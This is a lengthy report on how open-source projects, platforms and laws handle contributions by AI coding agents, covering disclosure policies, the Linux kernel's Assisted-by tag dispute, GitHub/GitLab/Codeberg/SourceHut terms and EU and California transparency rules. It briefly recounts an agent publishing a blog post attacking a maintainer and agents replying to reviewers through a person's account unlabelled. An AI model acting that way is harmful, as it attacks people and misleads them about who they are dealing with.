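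Many people contribute to open-source projects without saying who they are. Bitcoin's creator is still known only as Satoshi Nakamoto. The Linux kernel project required real names until 2023, when it began asking for a "known identity" instead. This allows established pseudonyms but not anonymous contributions.

A pseudonym can support trust because building a reputation takes time. If Ana has contributed good fixes as "leapfrog" for five years, Tom has reason to trust her next one without verifying her legal identity, and she has reason not to ruin the name.

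Agents weaken this arrangement by making it easy to build a record of useful contributions. An operator could run 50 accounts, let each fix small bugs for a few months, and abandon any that got into trouble. Shambaugh argues that public criticism cannot affect operators unless people can connect them to their agents.

But people can also exploit a pseudonym. An account called Jia Tan contributed to xz, a widely used compression tool, for more than two years and became a maintainer. The account then added a backdoor, which a developer discovered in March 2024. Nobody has publicly established who was behind it. If people wrote the code, as seems likely, a rule that applied only to agents and required them to have a traceable operator would not have prevented this.

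A maintainer also doesn't always need to know who operates an agent. Tom can reject lobster-fixer's code and block the account without learning anything about its operator. He needs to know more about the operator if he wants to stop them from returning under another name, or if the agent has already done harm and he wants someone to put it right.

### An identifier that only the platform can link to a person

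As a compromise, the platform could know who the operator is while everyone else sees a pseudonym. Ana would register her agent with GitHub, which would give it a random identifier and store her details separately. Tom would see that the agent had a registered operator, and he could message the operator through GitHub.

Without revealing Ana's name, GitHub could then block all of her agents from his project at once. It could also refuse to count one agent's approval of another's pull request if the same person ran both. And it could give her a different identifier in each project, so that outsiders couldn't use the identifiers to list everything she worked on.

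In the matplotlib case, Shambaugh could have contacted the operator on the first day instead of appealing to the public. The operator might have ignored him, but GitHub could have suspended the agent until the operator replied. Neither step would have required exposing the operator to an angry crowd, which was a real risk.

The scheme's value depends on how carefully GitHub checks the operator's details, and each stricter check requires the operator to give up more privacy. An email address takes a minute to create and may not identify anyone. A payment card is better evidence, but many teenagers and people in poorer countries don't have one. A government ID is stronger still, but a database of IDs would be a serious liability if stolen.

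Governments can still obtain the link between an agent and the person behind it when that link is kept private. A developer of software for evading censorship may have good reason to fear a legal demand for their name, and may use an agent for routine tasks, as other developers do. Platforms can also exclude people for political reasons. In 2019, GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US sanctions. If registration required an identity check, developers in such places could lose access to agents even where they could still contribute by hand.

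Projects that don't use GitHub would need another registrar or have to trust GitHub's identifiers. Some of them left GitHub because they didn't want one company to have so much control.

The easiest way around the scheme would be to run the agent from a personal account without registering, and the classifiers available in 2026 are too unreliable to catch most operators who do this. GitHub could ask every contributor to prove that they are a person, but this would also reduce the privacy of people who have never used an agent, and a verified person could still give an agent their access token.

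Operators who give an agent its own account should probably have to provide a working contact address and answer serious complaints. These requirements would have helped Shambaugh, and honest operators could meet them easily. Collecting government IDs is much harder to justify because the people most likely to cause harm can avoid the check by using an ordinary account.

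## What projects require contributors to disclose, and whether they do

Ana knows whether an agent wrote her leap-year fix, so the simplest way for Tom to find out is to ask her. Many projects now ask every contributor this question in writing. A disclosure rule needs no special software or identity check, but it depends on contributors reading the rule and answering honestly.

### What 281 policies require

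Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, collected AI policies from open-source projects and classified them by hand. They searched the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories still active in 2026 for dedicated files such as AI_POLICY.md, guidelines that mention AI, and policies inside agents' instruction files. They found 245 repositories with a policy and added 36 well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel. As a check, two of the researchers labelled 30 policies separately and agreed on 162 of 180 labels.

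Most of the policies (83.3%) permit or encourage AI in code contributions, and 14.9% forbid it. Permission usually has conditions. About two thirds of the policies require close human involvement, such as testing the code and being able to explain it, and 43.4% make the contributor responsible for the result. Bans are the exception in this sample, although some of the other policies set strict conditions. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, instead writes that most open-source projects have banned or heavily curtailed AI contributions.

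The policies divide almost evenly on disclosure:

| Rule on disclosing AI use | Policies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Required | 137 | 48.8% |
| Not mentioned | 131 | 46.6% |
| Explicitly not required | 13 | 4.6% |

These percentages describe projects that have a policy, and the search found one in only about 12% of the 2,000 popular repositories. Even if all 137 disclosure rules came from that group of 2,000, fewer than 7% of the group would require disclosure.

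The researchers also had to decide when a request counts as a requirement. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), an earlier study of 118 policies, lists Electron, a toolkit for desktop applications, among the projects that require disclosure, although Electron's rule begins "We encourage disclosure". The study found that 78% of policies allowed AI and 22% discouraged it. Hora and colleagues see no move towards restriction since then, and they are probably right. But "discouraged" is a wider category than "forbidden", so part of the drop from 22% to 14.9% may come from the change of wording.

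Hora and colleagues followed 92 dedicated policy files in the 10,000 most popular repositories. Projects created 84 of them in 2026 and had already revised about half of the 92. Only 31 commit messages clearly explained a revision, and seven of those concerned disclosure.

### Where the disclosure goes and what it contains

The 137 policies that require disclosure specify a place for it 105 times in total. The pull request description accounts for 64.7% of these mentions and the commit message for 26.7%. The rest are issue descriptions and comments. Some policies specify two places, so at least 32 don't specify any.

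Where contributors put a disclosure affects who can find it later. Most disclosures are in pull request descriptions, which aren't part of the Git history, so they help reviewers at the time but researchers and auditors who search that history won't find them.

The policies also differ on what a disclosure should contain. Of the 122 requirements that Hora and colleagues counted, 46% are for a description of how the contributor used AI, 32.8% for the agent's name, 13% for the extent of its use and 7.4% for the model version.

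Projects also disagree on how much AI use triggers the duty to disclose. Keras, a machine learning library, requires disclosure if a contributor used an agent "in any capacity" while creating the pull request. Actual, a budgeting application, asks for disclosure only when AI generated a significant portion of the contribution. Godot, a game engine, tries to define "substantial code" and presumes that a change of fewer than 15 lines is trivial. Ana's fix and its test might total 18 lines, so including the test could be enough to keep the change from being presumed trivial.

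Some projects ask contributors to choose a level of AI involvement. Kornia, a computer vision library, has three: human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated. Its policy states that the boundary between the last two is fuzzy and that no one will be punished for choosing the wrong one. The project shap has a file that instructs Claude to log its involvement as autonomous, assisted or advised.

Projects have no common disclosure format, and a contributor who follows one project's rule may break another's. Suppose Ana writes similar fixes for seven projects with Claude Code, which by default adds a Co-Authored-By trailer to the commit. Her commits would fare very differently under the rules that Hora and Robbes and their colleagues quote.

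| Project | Rule | Effect on Ana's default trailer |
|---|---|---|
| Apache Kafka | Use Co-Authored-By, Generated-by or a similar trailer | Meets the rule |
| Nextcloud | Declare AI use in the pull request and add Assisted-by to each commit | Wrong trailer |
| RustPython | State the tool and extent in both places, and use Assisted-by rather than Co-authored-by | Breaks the rule |
| Deno | Disclose in the pull request description | Wrong place |
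| Requests | Remove AI co-author tags | She must delete it |
| ClickHouse | No disclosure needed | Optional |
| Zig | No AI-generated content | Reveals a forbidden contribution |

### A ban, a duty and a ban on notes

The programming language Zig has one of the strictest rules on large language models (LLMs) in the study by Hora and colleagues: "No LLM-generated content, whether it be code or prose". A project with such a rule has no disclosed agent work to sort or label, because honest contributors who used an agent would not submit the work. The rule also gives dishonest contributors a strong reason to hide their use of agents.

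The Deno project, whose software runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, requires contributors to disclose any AI use in the pull request description. The project promises not to penalize contributors for using AI tools, but it will reject a pull request if it suspects undisclosed use.

A third kind of rule forbids disclosure. AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026), a template that any project can copy, lets contributors use any tools on their own machines, and maintainers will not ask about them. Contributors must submit only their own work and may not add notes about AI tools. The stated reason is that disclosure "does not make an unacceptable contribution acceptable". Maintainers may automatically close a contribution that discloses AI use.

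The argument has some force, because a note saying that Claude wrote the code can read like an excuse made in advance, and a reviewer needs someone who will answer for the change whatever produced it. But the template also requires contributors to affirm that they wrote the submission themselves. If Ana's agent wrote the fix and she checked every line, she can truthfully claim to understand it, but not to have written it. In the template, the project promises never to ask about her workflow, so this contradiction would normally stay hidden.

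The Python library Requests lets contributors use AI tools during development, but they must remove any AI co-author tags and "take full ownership of every line". Such rules establish who is responsible for the code but remove evidence of how it was written. Because contributors who follow the rule remove the tags, a missing tag in Requests doesn't show that a person wrote the code.

### Signing off on a patch

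Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have had one of the longest public arguments about disclosure. They mostly send changes, called patches, by email. The maintainer responsible for the part of the kernel being changed reviews the patch, turns it into a commit and passes it up through other maintainers to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux.

Every Linux kernel patch needs a Signed-off-by trailer, with which the contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The kernel adopted this short statement in 2004, when the software company SCO was suing IBM over code it alleged IBM had copied into Linux. The contributor certifies either that they created the change and have the right to submit it under the project's licence, that they based it on earlier work whose licence permits this, or that they received it from someone who certified the same.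 They also accept that the record of their contribution is public. Each maintainer who passes the patch on adds another sign-off, so the trailers record its route.

If Ana had fixed the leap-year bug in the kernel under the first version of its AI rule, the end of the commit message might have looked like this:

```
Fix crash on 29 February

Assisted-by: Claude:claude-sonnet-5
Signed-off-by: Ana <ana@example.org>
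Signed-off-by: Tom <tom@example.org>
```

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* does not allow agents to sign off on patches, stating that "Only humans can legally certify" the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The certificate is a promise about legal rights, and it would mean little from a program that nobody can sue or question. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility.

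This makes clear who is responsible, but the submitter learns nothing new from it. A model may reproduce someone else's code from its training data without any sign that it has. Corbet (2025), in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*, points out that the people who submit such patches are unlikely to be better able than maintainers to judge their copyright status. Ana can therefore sincerely certify that status with no practical way to check it.

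### How the Assisted-by tag began

The kernel's debate over disclosure began in mid-2025. In a talk that June, the developer Sasha Levin discussed a kernel patch he had made with an LLM. The maintainer who had accepted the patch was surprised to learn of the LLM's role. The next month, David Alan Gilbert proposed a Generated-by trailer for patches with substantial machine-generated content. Gilbert's *[RFC PATCH] docs* (2025) also asked for the prompt, where possible, so that others could learn from it. Levin suggested using the existing Co-developed-by trailer instead, and others preferred a new one, Assisted-by.

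Corbet's account of the debate contains most of the arguments that people made again a year later. Kees Cook thought a trailer would help anyone who needed to find every patch a particular tool had made. Steve Rostedt wanted to look for patterns in the bugs a tool introduced. Laurent Pinchart mentioned copyright problems. Jakub Kicinski objected that the information mattered only during review, so a permanent record was "just free advertising". Mark Brown expected people to use the tools whatever the rule, and thought it better to encourage them to be open about it.

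They also struggled to say what counts as assistance. Levin asked whether code completion would require disclosure, and Rostedt suggested requiring it whenever AI creates an algorithm for the developer.

Levin wrote the eventual rule, which appeared with Linux 7.0 in April 2026. His *[PATCH v2] docs* describes it as following the consensus of the 2025 Maintainers Summit. The trailer had to name the agent and model version, and could also list specialised analysis tools, but not basic ones such as editors. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, the rule came from a promise to put something in writing, without a commitment to enforce it.

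At first, the kernel's main guide for contributors did not mention the rule. At the end of March, Corbet proposed adding a short paragraph "in the hope that a few more contributors will see it". The paragraph warned that failing to acknowledge AI use "may impede the acceptance of your work" and named no other penalty.

### How many commits carry the tag

Anyone with the kernel's history can count the tags. The figures below leave out merge commits, which join branches. An "rc" is a release candidate, a test version before the final release.

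| Commits counted | Date | With an Assisted-by tag | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7.0 | April 2026 | 31 of 14,251 | 0.2% |
| Waiting for version 7.1 | April 2026 | 105 of more than 12,000 | Under 0.9% |
| Version 7.2-rc1 | July 2026 | 706 | About 5% |
| Version 7.3, up to rc7 | October 2026 | About 1,850 of 18,533 | About 10% |

The April figures come from Corbet's *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (2026), and the July figure comes from one of Corbet's emails. The October figures come from a proposal by Levin, as reported in Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

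The tagged share grew about fiftyfold in six months, but this doesn't show that contributors became more honest. The rate of compliance is the share of commits with a tag divided by the share that really had AI help:

$$\text{compliance}=\frac{\text{tagged share}}{\text{true AI share}}$$

Only the top half of the fraction is known. If AI helped with 20% of commits in both July and October, compliance rose from a quarter to a half. If AI's share rose from 10% to 40% over the same period, compliance fell from a half to a quarter. The tag counts fit both stories equally well. (The formula also assumes that contributors never add the tag without having used AI, and that nobody removes it afterwards. At least one kernel maintainer did remove it.)

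Many kernel developers believe the true share is far above the tagged one, though they don't know by how much. In April Corbet wrote that many contributors had clearly been omitting the tag when they should add it. Version 7.0 had a record 2,362 developers, 489 of them new to the kernel. Corbet said he would not be surprised if quite a few of the newcomers were using AI, but called this "all guesswork". In July he asked other developers what they thought the true share was.

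According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*, Torvalds credited AI fixes with most of the progress in a later kernel. If AI had produced even half of that kernel's commits and contributors had tagged 10% of all commits, four in five AI-assisted commits would have had no tag. But "most of the progress" is an impression rather than a count of commits, so the calculation is no more reliable than that impression.

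### The dispute of July 2026

The argument resumed because Jori Koolstra read the documentation and followed the rule, naming the model in some clean-up commits. By Koolstra's account, doing so "triggered this whole discussion".

On 1 July the maintainer Christian Brauner asked why the kernel project required so much detail. In Brauner's *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* (2026), he complained that the history had begun to work like a free advertising platform for AI companies. He also thought that hardly anyone outside the core group disclosed their use of AI. He would have preferred to end the requirement, but as a compromise he proposed letting contributors write "Assisted-by: LLM" without naming the product.

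The next day Jeff Layton proposed deleting the requirement. He objected that not everyone followed it, that it advertised proprietary products, and that nobody had made clear why kernel developers were collecting the information. He argued that they should first decide what they wanted to do with the data and how to make it more reliable.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, wanted to keep the tag as a signal that a patch needed a different kind of review from one made only by a person. He didn't care about the product name and suggested that people could make one up. If he suspected that someone had left the tag out, he could ask, and if they lied, "that's on them". Pinchart also used the information to decide how to review a patch and how much priority to give it, but he needed it only at submission and in human-readable form.

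Brauner and Kroah-Hartman were partly talking about different uses of the tag. Reviewers use it before the merge, and it can help them even if half the contributors omit it, because each honest tag still gives them information about one patch. Low compliance is a much bigger problem for someone studying the history years later, who needs the tags to be fairly complete.

Corbet explained the reasons for recording the model, as he remembered them. If a court ruled against a particular model over copyright, developers could find the commits it might have tainted. They could do the same if a model turned out to introduce a certain type of security flaw. He couldn't guess whether either use would ever matter. But he thought that the kernel had to find a serious way of enforcing the rule or drop it, because ["A rule that everybody ignores is less than useful."]

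Other developers doubted that anyone could enforce it. Mauro Carvalho Chehab suggested having Sashiko, an AI program that reviews kernel patches, identify AI-written ones and add a warning. Carvalho Chehab thought this would probably be more reliable than asking people, since bad AI patches are usually easy to recognise by their flowery descriptions and pointless rewrites. That may be true of bad patches, but a careful contributor's AI patch is much harder to recognise. The best detector that Horikawa and colleagues tested on ordinary commits was wrong about two thirds of the commits it flagged.

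### How the tag became "Assisted-by: LLM"

Brauner's compromise won, but Corbet sent it out again for approval on 22 July, in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (2026), because he didn't think it was his role to set such a policy without a consensus. He also said that at least one maintainer was removing Assisted-by tags from patches before applying them.

Maintainers can easily remove an AI disclosure tag under the kernel's email system, because they create the commit from the emailed patch and can edit the message first. If a maintainer removes the tag, the history will show no AI involvement even if the contributor disclosed it correctly, and anyone counting tags will classify the patch as undisclosed.

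Corbet didn't give the maintainer's name or reason, but he asked whether leaving out the product names would end the practice, which suggests that the maintainer objected to advertising. If so, a rule meant to preserve information had led someone to delete it, and a less detailed tag was more likely to be kept.

The revised version of the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* gives the format as "Assisted-by: LLM", followed by any analysis tools. This also helped developers who can't name their model. Theodore Ts'o noted that some may be using unreleased products with secret names, and Kroah-Hartman knew of companies that refuse to let the name appear. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested that contributors could describe the work instead, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". A reviewer would learn more from this description than from the model's name, and Ryabitsev had found it easy to teach an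 agent to add one.

After the change, developers could no longer run the searches that Corbet had described. Suppose researchers discover that code from one model often fails to release memory after an error. Under the old format, a developer could search for the model's name and perhaps find 150 of the 706 tagged commits in version 7.2-rc1. Under the new format, a search returns every tagged commit without showing which model was used, so the developer would have to check about 1,850 commits in version 7.3.

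The loss is smaller than it looks, because a search for the old tag would have missed every commit whose author left it out. A developer worried about a dangerous flaw would have had to check those commits too. Contributors could also name the wrong model by accident. The old tag might have helped developers decide where to look first, but not find every relevant commit.

### From the history to the cover letter

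Within a few months, the maintainers turned against the shorter tag as well. In October Levin, who had written the original rule, proposed removing the requirement. Linuxiac reports that he did so because about 10% of commits had the tag although developers believed AI use was much wider, many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others deliberately ignored it. The proposal also removed the tag from checkpatch.pl, a script that contributors run to find mistakes in a patch. Kroah-Hartman, who had defended the tag in July, now supported dropping it.

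Pinchart argued that clear expectations about AI were useful even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied that the kernel would not make "stupid rules" against using tools, but he was talking about restrictions on AI use. Requiring someone to disclose a tool demands much less than forbidding it, so his argument doesn't by itself count against the disclosure tag.

Posch reported on 15 October that key maintainers had made the decision and that the change seemed certain to go ahead. Linuxiac cautioned the next day that it had not yet been merged into the kernel.

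The maintainers still wanted to know how contributors had made their patches. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes the news site LWN, which reported agreement that the information need not be in the permanent record and a suggestion to put it in the cover letter instead. A cover letter is an email that introduces a series of patches, and the mailing list's archive keeps it, but Git doesn't store it when the maintainer applies the patches. For a single patch, a contributor can write a note below a line of three dashes, and Git leaves that note out of the commit too.

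This arrangement suits reviewers such as Pinchart and removes the advertising, but it makes AI-assisted commits harder to trace. To find them, a developer would have to match each commit to an old email and read the disclosure, which contributors can word however they like.

LPAR, a personal blog, objects that it will be hard to tell whether AI code introduced a defect. It also warns that companies could escape the kernel's licence, which depends on copyright. The US Copyright Office expects applicants to identify AI-generated material in a work, and LPAR argues that nobody can enforce the copyright if nobody can tell which parts a machine wrote.

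The first objection is reasonable, though many AI-assisted commits already lacked the tags. The second goes too far, because the guidance that LPAR quotes is about applications to register a work, and the kernel contains decades of code that people wrote before AI coding tools existed. The "Assisted-by" tag was also never precise enough for the purpose, since it covers a whole commit and doesn't show which lines came from a machine.

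### Why contributors might not disclose

Vlastimil Babka, who works on the kernel's memory management, explained the incentive not to disclose in an exchange with Pinchart in July, the day after Brauner's proposal. If a patch looks AI-written but has no tag, a maintainer can ask about it, but the contributor can deny using AI, and there is "no definite proof". Babka thought this had probably already happened in his part of the kernel. He argued that the rule then penalises the people who disclose, "so obviously they won't".

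Someone replied in the same thread that not disclosing also carries a risk. Kernel development runs largely on trust, and maintainers who catch a contributor deceiving them will demand more of that person's later patches or refuse them.

Both can be right, for different contributors. Let *c* be the cost of disclosing, *p* the chance that a maintainer catches someone who doesn't, and *L* the loss from being caught. A contributor who thinks only of their own interest will disclose if:

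$$c<p\,L$$

Suppose disclosure adds a week to the review. A developer who contributes all year might lose the equivalent of 26 weeks if the maintainers stopped trusting them, so they are better off disclosing if the chance of being caught is above one in 26, or about 4%. A newcomer with a single patch might lose only the three weeks they had spent on it, so the chance would have to be above one in three. These numbers are invented, but the pattern fits Brauner's impression that core contributors disclose and most others don't.

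The consequences of disclosing AI use depend on the project. Deno promises no penalty for AI use, and Electron says in its policy that it does not use disclosure to police tools. A project that copies the *Human Responsible* template may close a contribution because of the disclosure itself. The kernel is somewhere in between, since Kroah-Hartman and Pinchart both said that they review tagged patches differently, and a different priority could mean a longer wait. That may be a sensible use of a reviewer's time, but it is also the disadvantage that Babka described.

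Some contributors fail to disclose AI use for reasons other than avoiding scrutiny. They may not have read the rule, may consider their use too minor to mention, or may work for an employer that forbids them to name the tool. Projects can easily reach contributors who haven't read the rule, for example by adding a question to the pull request form. But a form does little to stop people who have decided to hide their use, and one participant in the kernel debate cited a submitter who had apparently refused to follow the rules even after a maintainer raised them.

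Babka and the others described their own experience and did not measure the size of the penalty. Comparing the acceptance rates of tagged and untagged patches would not measure it either, because the untagged group contains an unknown number of undisclosed AI patches, and contributors who disclose may differ in skill or send larger changes. A fair test would show reviewers the same patches with and without a tag, assigned at random, and would need the reviewers' consent. In 2021 Kroah-Hartman banned the University of Minnesota from contributing after researchers there had sent the kernel deliberately flawed patches to see whether reviewers would notice.

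A penalty might also shrink as AI use spreads. Koolstra asked whether contributors would have to tag patches that Sashiko had only reviewed. Posch reports that the kernel has secured a budget to run several leading models on each patch. If a contributor writes a patch by hand and then corrects three mistakes that a model found, AI has assisted in the ordinary sense. Once nearly every patch could carry the tag, it would no longer help Kroah-Hartman choose which ones to review differently. A description of what the AI did, as Ryabitsev proposed, would still be useful to him.

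## Platform terms and laws on labelling agents

The kernel's maintainers can refuse a patch, but they have no contract with its sender. A code-hosting platform has one with every user, because opening an account requires accepting its terms. Laws can also impose duties on the companies that make agents. Most of these terms and laws use general words such as "bot", "text" and "interact", so deciding whether they apply to a pull request often takes some interpretation.

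### GitHub's terms

GitHub's current terms took effect on 27 April 2026. The human who creates an account must be at least 13 and give a valid email address, but a free personal account doesn't need a real name. One person may have one free personal account and one free machine account for automated tasks.

If the operator of lobster-fixer filled in the registration form by hand, GitHub permits the account and holds the operator responsible for it, although Tom still can't see who the operator is. If the agent registered itself, the account breaks GitHub's rules. An operator who ran 50 free accounts would also exceed GitHub's limit. But the account rules don't require operators to label machine accounts as such, in the account's name or anywhere else.

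They also don't require Ana to declare that an agent uses her personal account. They forbid people from sharing a login, but that rule doesn't mention software.

GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* do not require anyone to declare an agent. The closest rules forbid impersonating someone, "fraudulently misrepresenting your identity", and "automated inauthentic activity". Tom would have a weak argument that an agent posting an ordinary bug fix as Ana is inauthentic, because Ana is using her own name and the phrase appears in a list with spam, fake accounts and automated starring. He would have a stronger argument against an operator whose agent told him that it was a person. GitHub has full discretion over enforcement, so it could interpret the rules more broadly without changing the text.

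### What GitHub labels by itself

GitHub labels the work of its own cloud agent, Copilot, and during 2026 it added the developer's name in more places. Automatically generated release notes used to credit Copilot's pull requests to Copilot alone. They now name the developer "with @copilot", according to GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026).

The change to author searches may put agents' work into researchers' samples of human work. GitHub planned to extend the change to its APIs on 16 July 2026. A script that downloads every pull request with Ana as author could then also collect Copilot's pull requests.

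A GitHub change in October makes it easier to expose false names. *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026) describes a permanent record of which account pushed each commit, shown beside the author and committer. A project can also block pushes if the committer's email address doesn't belong to the account that is pushing. The record would show the account of a stranger who commits under Ana's name, but if Ana's agent pushed with her login, it would appear as Ana and pass the email check. Only GitHub Enterprise customers can ask to join the preview, so it does little for most volunteer projects yet.

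EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that, by GitHub's count, more than 40% of the pull requests opened in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. GitHub evidently has some way of counting agents' work, yet a pull request that an agent submits through its user's login may still reach Tom without a label.

### GitLab, Codeberg and SourceHut

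Under the subscription agreement that GitLab retired in November 2025, a user could be a person or a machine, and the customer was responsible for every use of the account, including use it didn't know about. GitLab's current terms include its *AI Functionality Terms*, which treat the output of GitLab's AI features as the customer's own content. These provisions assign responsibility for an agent's work but don't require anyone to label it.

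GitLab labels some agent work automatically. When Ana starts one of its cloud agents, the commits show a service account that GitLab creates for the agent, but the merge request (GitLab's term for a pull request) appears under Ana's name. GitLab explains that security and accounting standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 typically forbid one person from both writing and approving a change. It therefore treats prompting an AI to write code as "equivalent to writing the code yourself".

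An earlier version of GitLab's page named the service account as the primary author and the person as the secondary one. GitLab has since swapped them, much as GitHub did in its searches. This assigns responsibility sensibly, but someone who reads only the list of merge requests will see the person's name and may not notice the agent.

Two smaller platforms chose to restrict AI-made projects instead of labelling them. Codeberg belongs to a German non-profit association, whose members voted 358 to 144 in July 2026 to prohibit "vibe-coded" projects. According to Codeberg's informal guidance in *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*, projects that agents create autonomously or that people write with heavy use of language models may no longer be welcome, but accepting some AI-generated contributions is unlikely to cause problems for a project with an active community.

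The guidance also lists users who send AI contributions that break a project's own policy. So if Tom's project were on Codeberg and required disclosure, Ana could get into trouble with both Tom and the platform for hiding her agent. Of the four platforms, Codeberg comes closest to requiring disclosure, but users only have to disclose if the project requires it.

In *Codeberg Divides*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) objects to the new terms. He accepts that Codeberg may run its platform as it likes, but wants a host to be predictable and reasonably neutral towards the software it carries. Predictability is a fair concern, since the guidance gives no measure of "heavy use".

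SourceHut's terms go further and, since 10 September 2026, have prohibited new projects from hosting "original content written with or which facilitates the use of LLMs". Because the ban covers only "original" content, projects may still host copies of outside projects such as Linux. Developers may also ask a model privately to review code they wrote themselves. SourceHut relies on users' honesty rather than detection tools, but it will suspend people it finds to have lied (SourceHut, 2026). If Ana's fix were on SourceHut, labelling it accurately would mean admitting that she had broken the terms.

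### The EU AI Act: telling people they are dealing with an AI

The EU's AI Act gives most of its duties to providers or deployers. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. A deployer uses the system, but personal, non-professional use doesn't count, so a hobbyist who runs an agent at home isn't a deployer. The Act exempts much open-source AI from its other rules but not from the transparency duties in Article 50, so an agent's maker must still meet them if it publishes the agent's code.

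Under Article 50(1), the provider of an AI system intended to interact directly with people must design it so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, treats it as covering agents as well as chatbots.

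If Copilot opens a pull request and answers Tom's review comments, he is interacting with an AI, and he can see that from the account name. If Ana runs Claude Code on her laptop and posts the result herself, the agent interacts with Ana, and Tom interacts only with her.

The law is less clear if the agent answers Tom by itself through Ana's account. Tom is talking to an AI without knowing it, but Article 50(1) puts the duty on the provider, Anthropic, not on Ana. Anthropic could argue that it designed Claude Code to interact with the developer who runs it, while Tom could reply that a program able to post comments is plainly meant to reach other people. No court seems to have settled this.

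### The EU AI Act: marking what a system generates

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text as AI-generated in a machine-readable way. It has also applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Agents such as Claude Code and Copilot were on the market well before August, so they had the later deadline, which has now passed.

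The Act doesn't define text, which arguably includes source code. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude code and its comments from the marking duty. William Fry, probably working from the Commission's May 2026 draft, explains that code is a technical output, whereas the duty concerns content that people read and that could mislead them. The firm thinks the exclusion doesn't cover documentation or explanatory text that the same system writes separately, and warns that the boundary is uncertain.

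On that reading, the few lines that fix the leap-year bug don't need a mark, but the agent's description of the pull request probably does. The commit message might need one too, because it also explains the change in ordinary language. That is odd for a maintainer who cares mainly about the code.

A Co-Authored-By trailer might count as the mark, since software can read it. But the Act also requires marks to be robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, and Ana can switch the trailer off. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, the Commission found no single technique good enough and expects providers to combine several. Anthropic's watermark could be a second mark, although most commit messages are too short for anyone to detect it reliably.

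The duty doesn't apply where a system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user gave it. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* gives spelling and grammar correction as examples. If Ana writes her own description and a model fixes the spelling, the provider doesn't have to mark it, but the exception is unlikely to apply if she types "describe this change" and the model writes three paragraphs.

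### The EU AI Act: disclosing published text

Under Article 50(4), deployers must disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if a human has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. This duty has also applied since 2 August 2026.

A message explaining a calendar bug hardly informs the public on a matter of public interest. A public warning about a serious flaw in widely used software might, but the exception for human review should apply if Tom reads the warning before publishing it in the project's name.

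The blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh appeared before the duty took effect, but a similar post today might count as public-interest text, since the original accused the maintainer of a major project of prejudice. The operator said they hadn't read the post before it was published, so human review would not be a defence. But the duty wouldn't apply to an operator who ran the agent as a hobby, because they wouldn't be a deployer.

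### Who enforces Article 50

National market surveillance authorities enforce these duties, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). The Commission's guidelines are meant to guide the authorities but are not binding, as Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to Ecovis' *AI made it?*, so the court could still overturn the exclusion of source code if someone challenged it.

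Providers can also sign a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling. Reed Smith (2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate for showing compliance. A provider that doesn't sign has to convince the authorities that its own measures are adequate.

### California's two laws

California's bot disclosure law, passed in 2018, took effect in July 2019. Section 17941 of the state's Business and Professions Code makes it unlawful to use a bot to communicate online with a person in California under three conditions:

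- The user intends to mislead the person about the bot's artificial identity.
- The purpose is to deceive the person about the content of the communication.
- The deception is meant to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

The law defines a bot as an automated account for which "all or substantially all" of the actions are not the result of a person. Someone who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable.

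Ana's fix doesn't sell anything or concern an election, so the law doesn't require a label on any of her four routes. Her own account probably isn't a bot anyway if she still does much of the work on it herself. The law could apply if a company ran an automated account that posed as a satisfied user in a project's discussions and recommended the company's paid service.

The 2018 law sets no penalty of its own, names no enforcing body, and places no duty on platforms. To enforce it, the state's attorney general and local prosecutors would probably have to rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

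The California AI Transparency Act of 2024 is closer in purpose to the EU's marking duty. It took effect on 2 August 2026, after a 2025 amendment delayed it. It covers providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in California. These providers must embed a hidden disclosure in the content their systems create, let users add a visible one, and offer a free detection tool. The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

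These duties cover images, video and audio but not text, so they don't apply to a commit's code, message or trailers. If Ana's agent also drew a logo for the calendar library, the provider might have to mark the image file.

From 1 January 2027, the 2025 amendment also prohibits sites that offer generative AI systems for download from knowingly distributing ones that don't add the required disclosures. GitHub hosts the source code of many such systems, so the rule could affect which projects it carries, but it wouldn't require GitHub to label pull requests.

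### China's labelling measures

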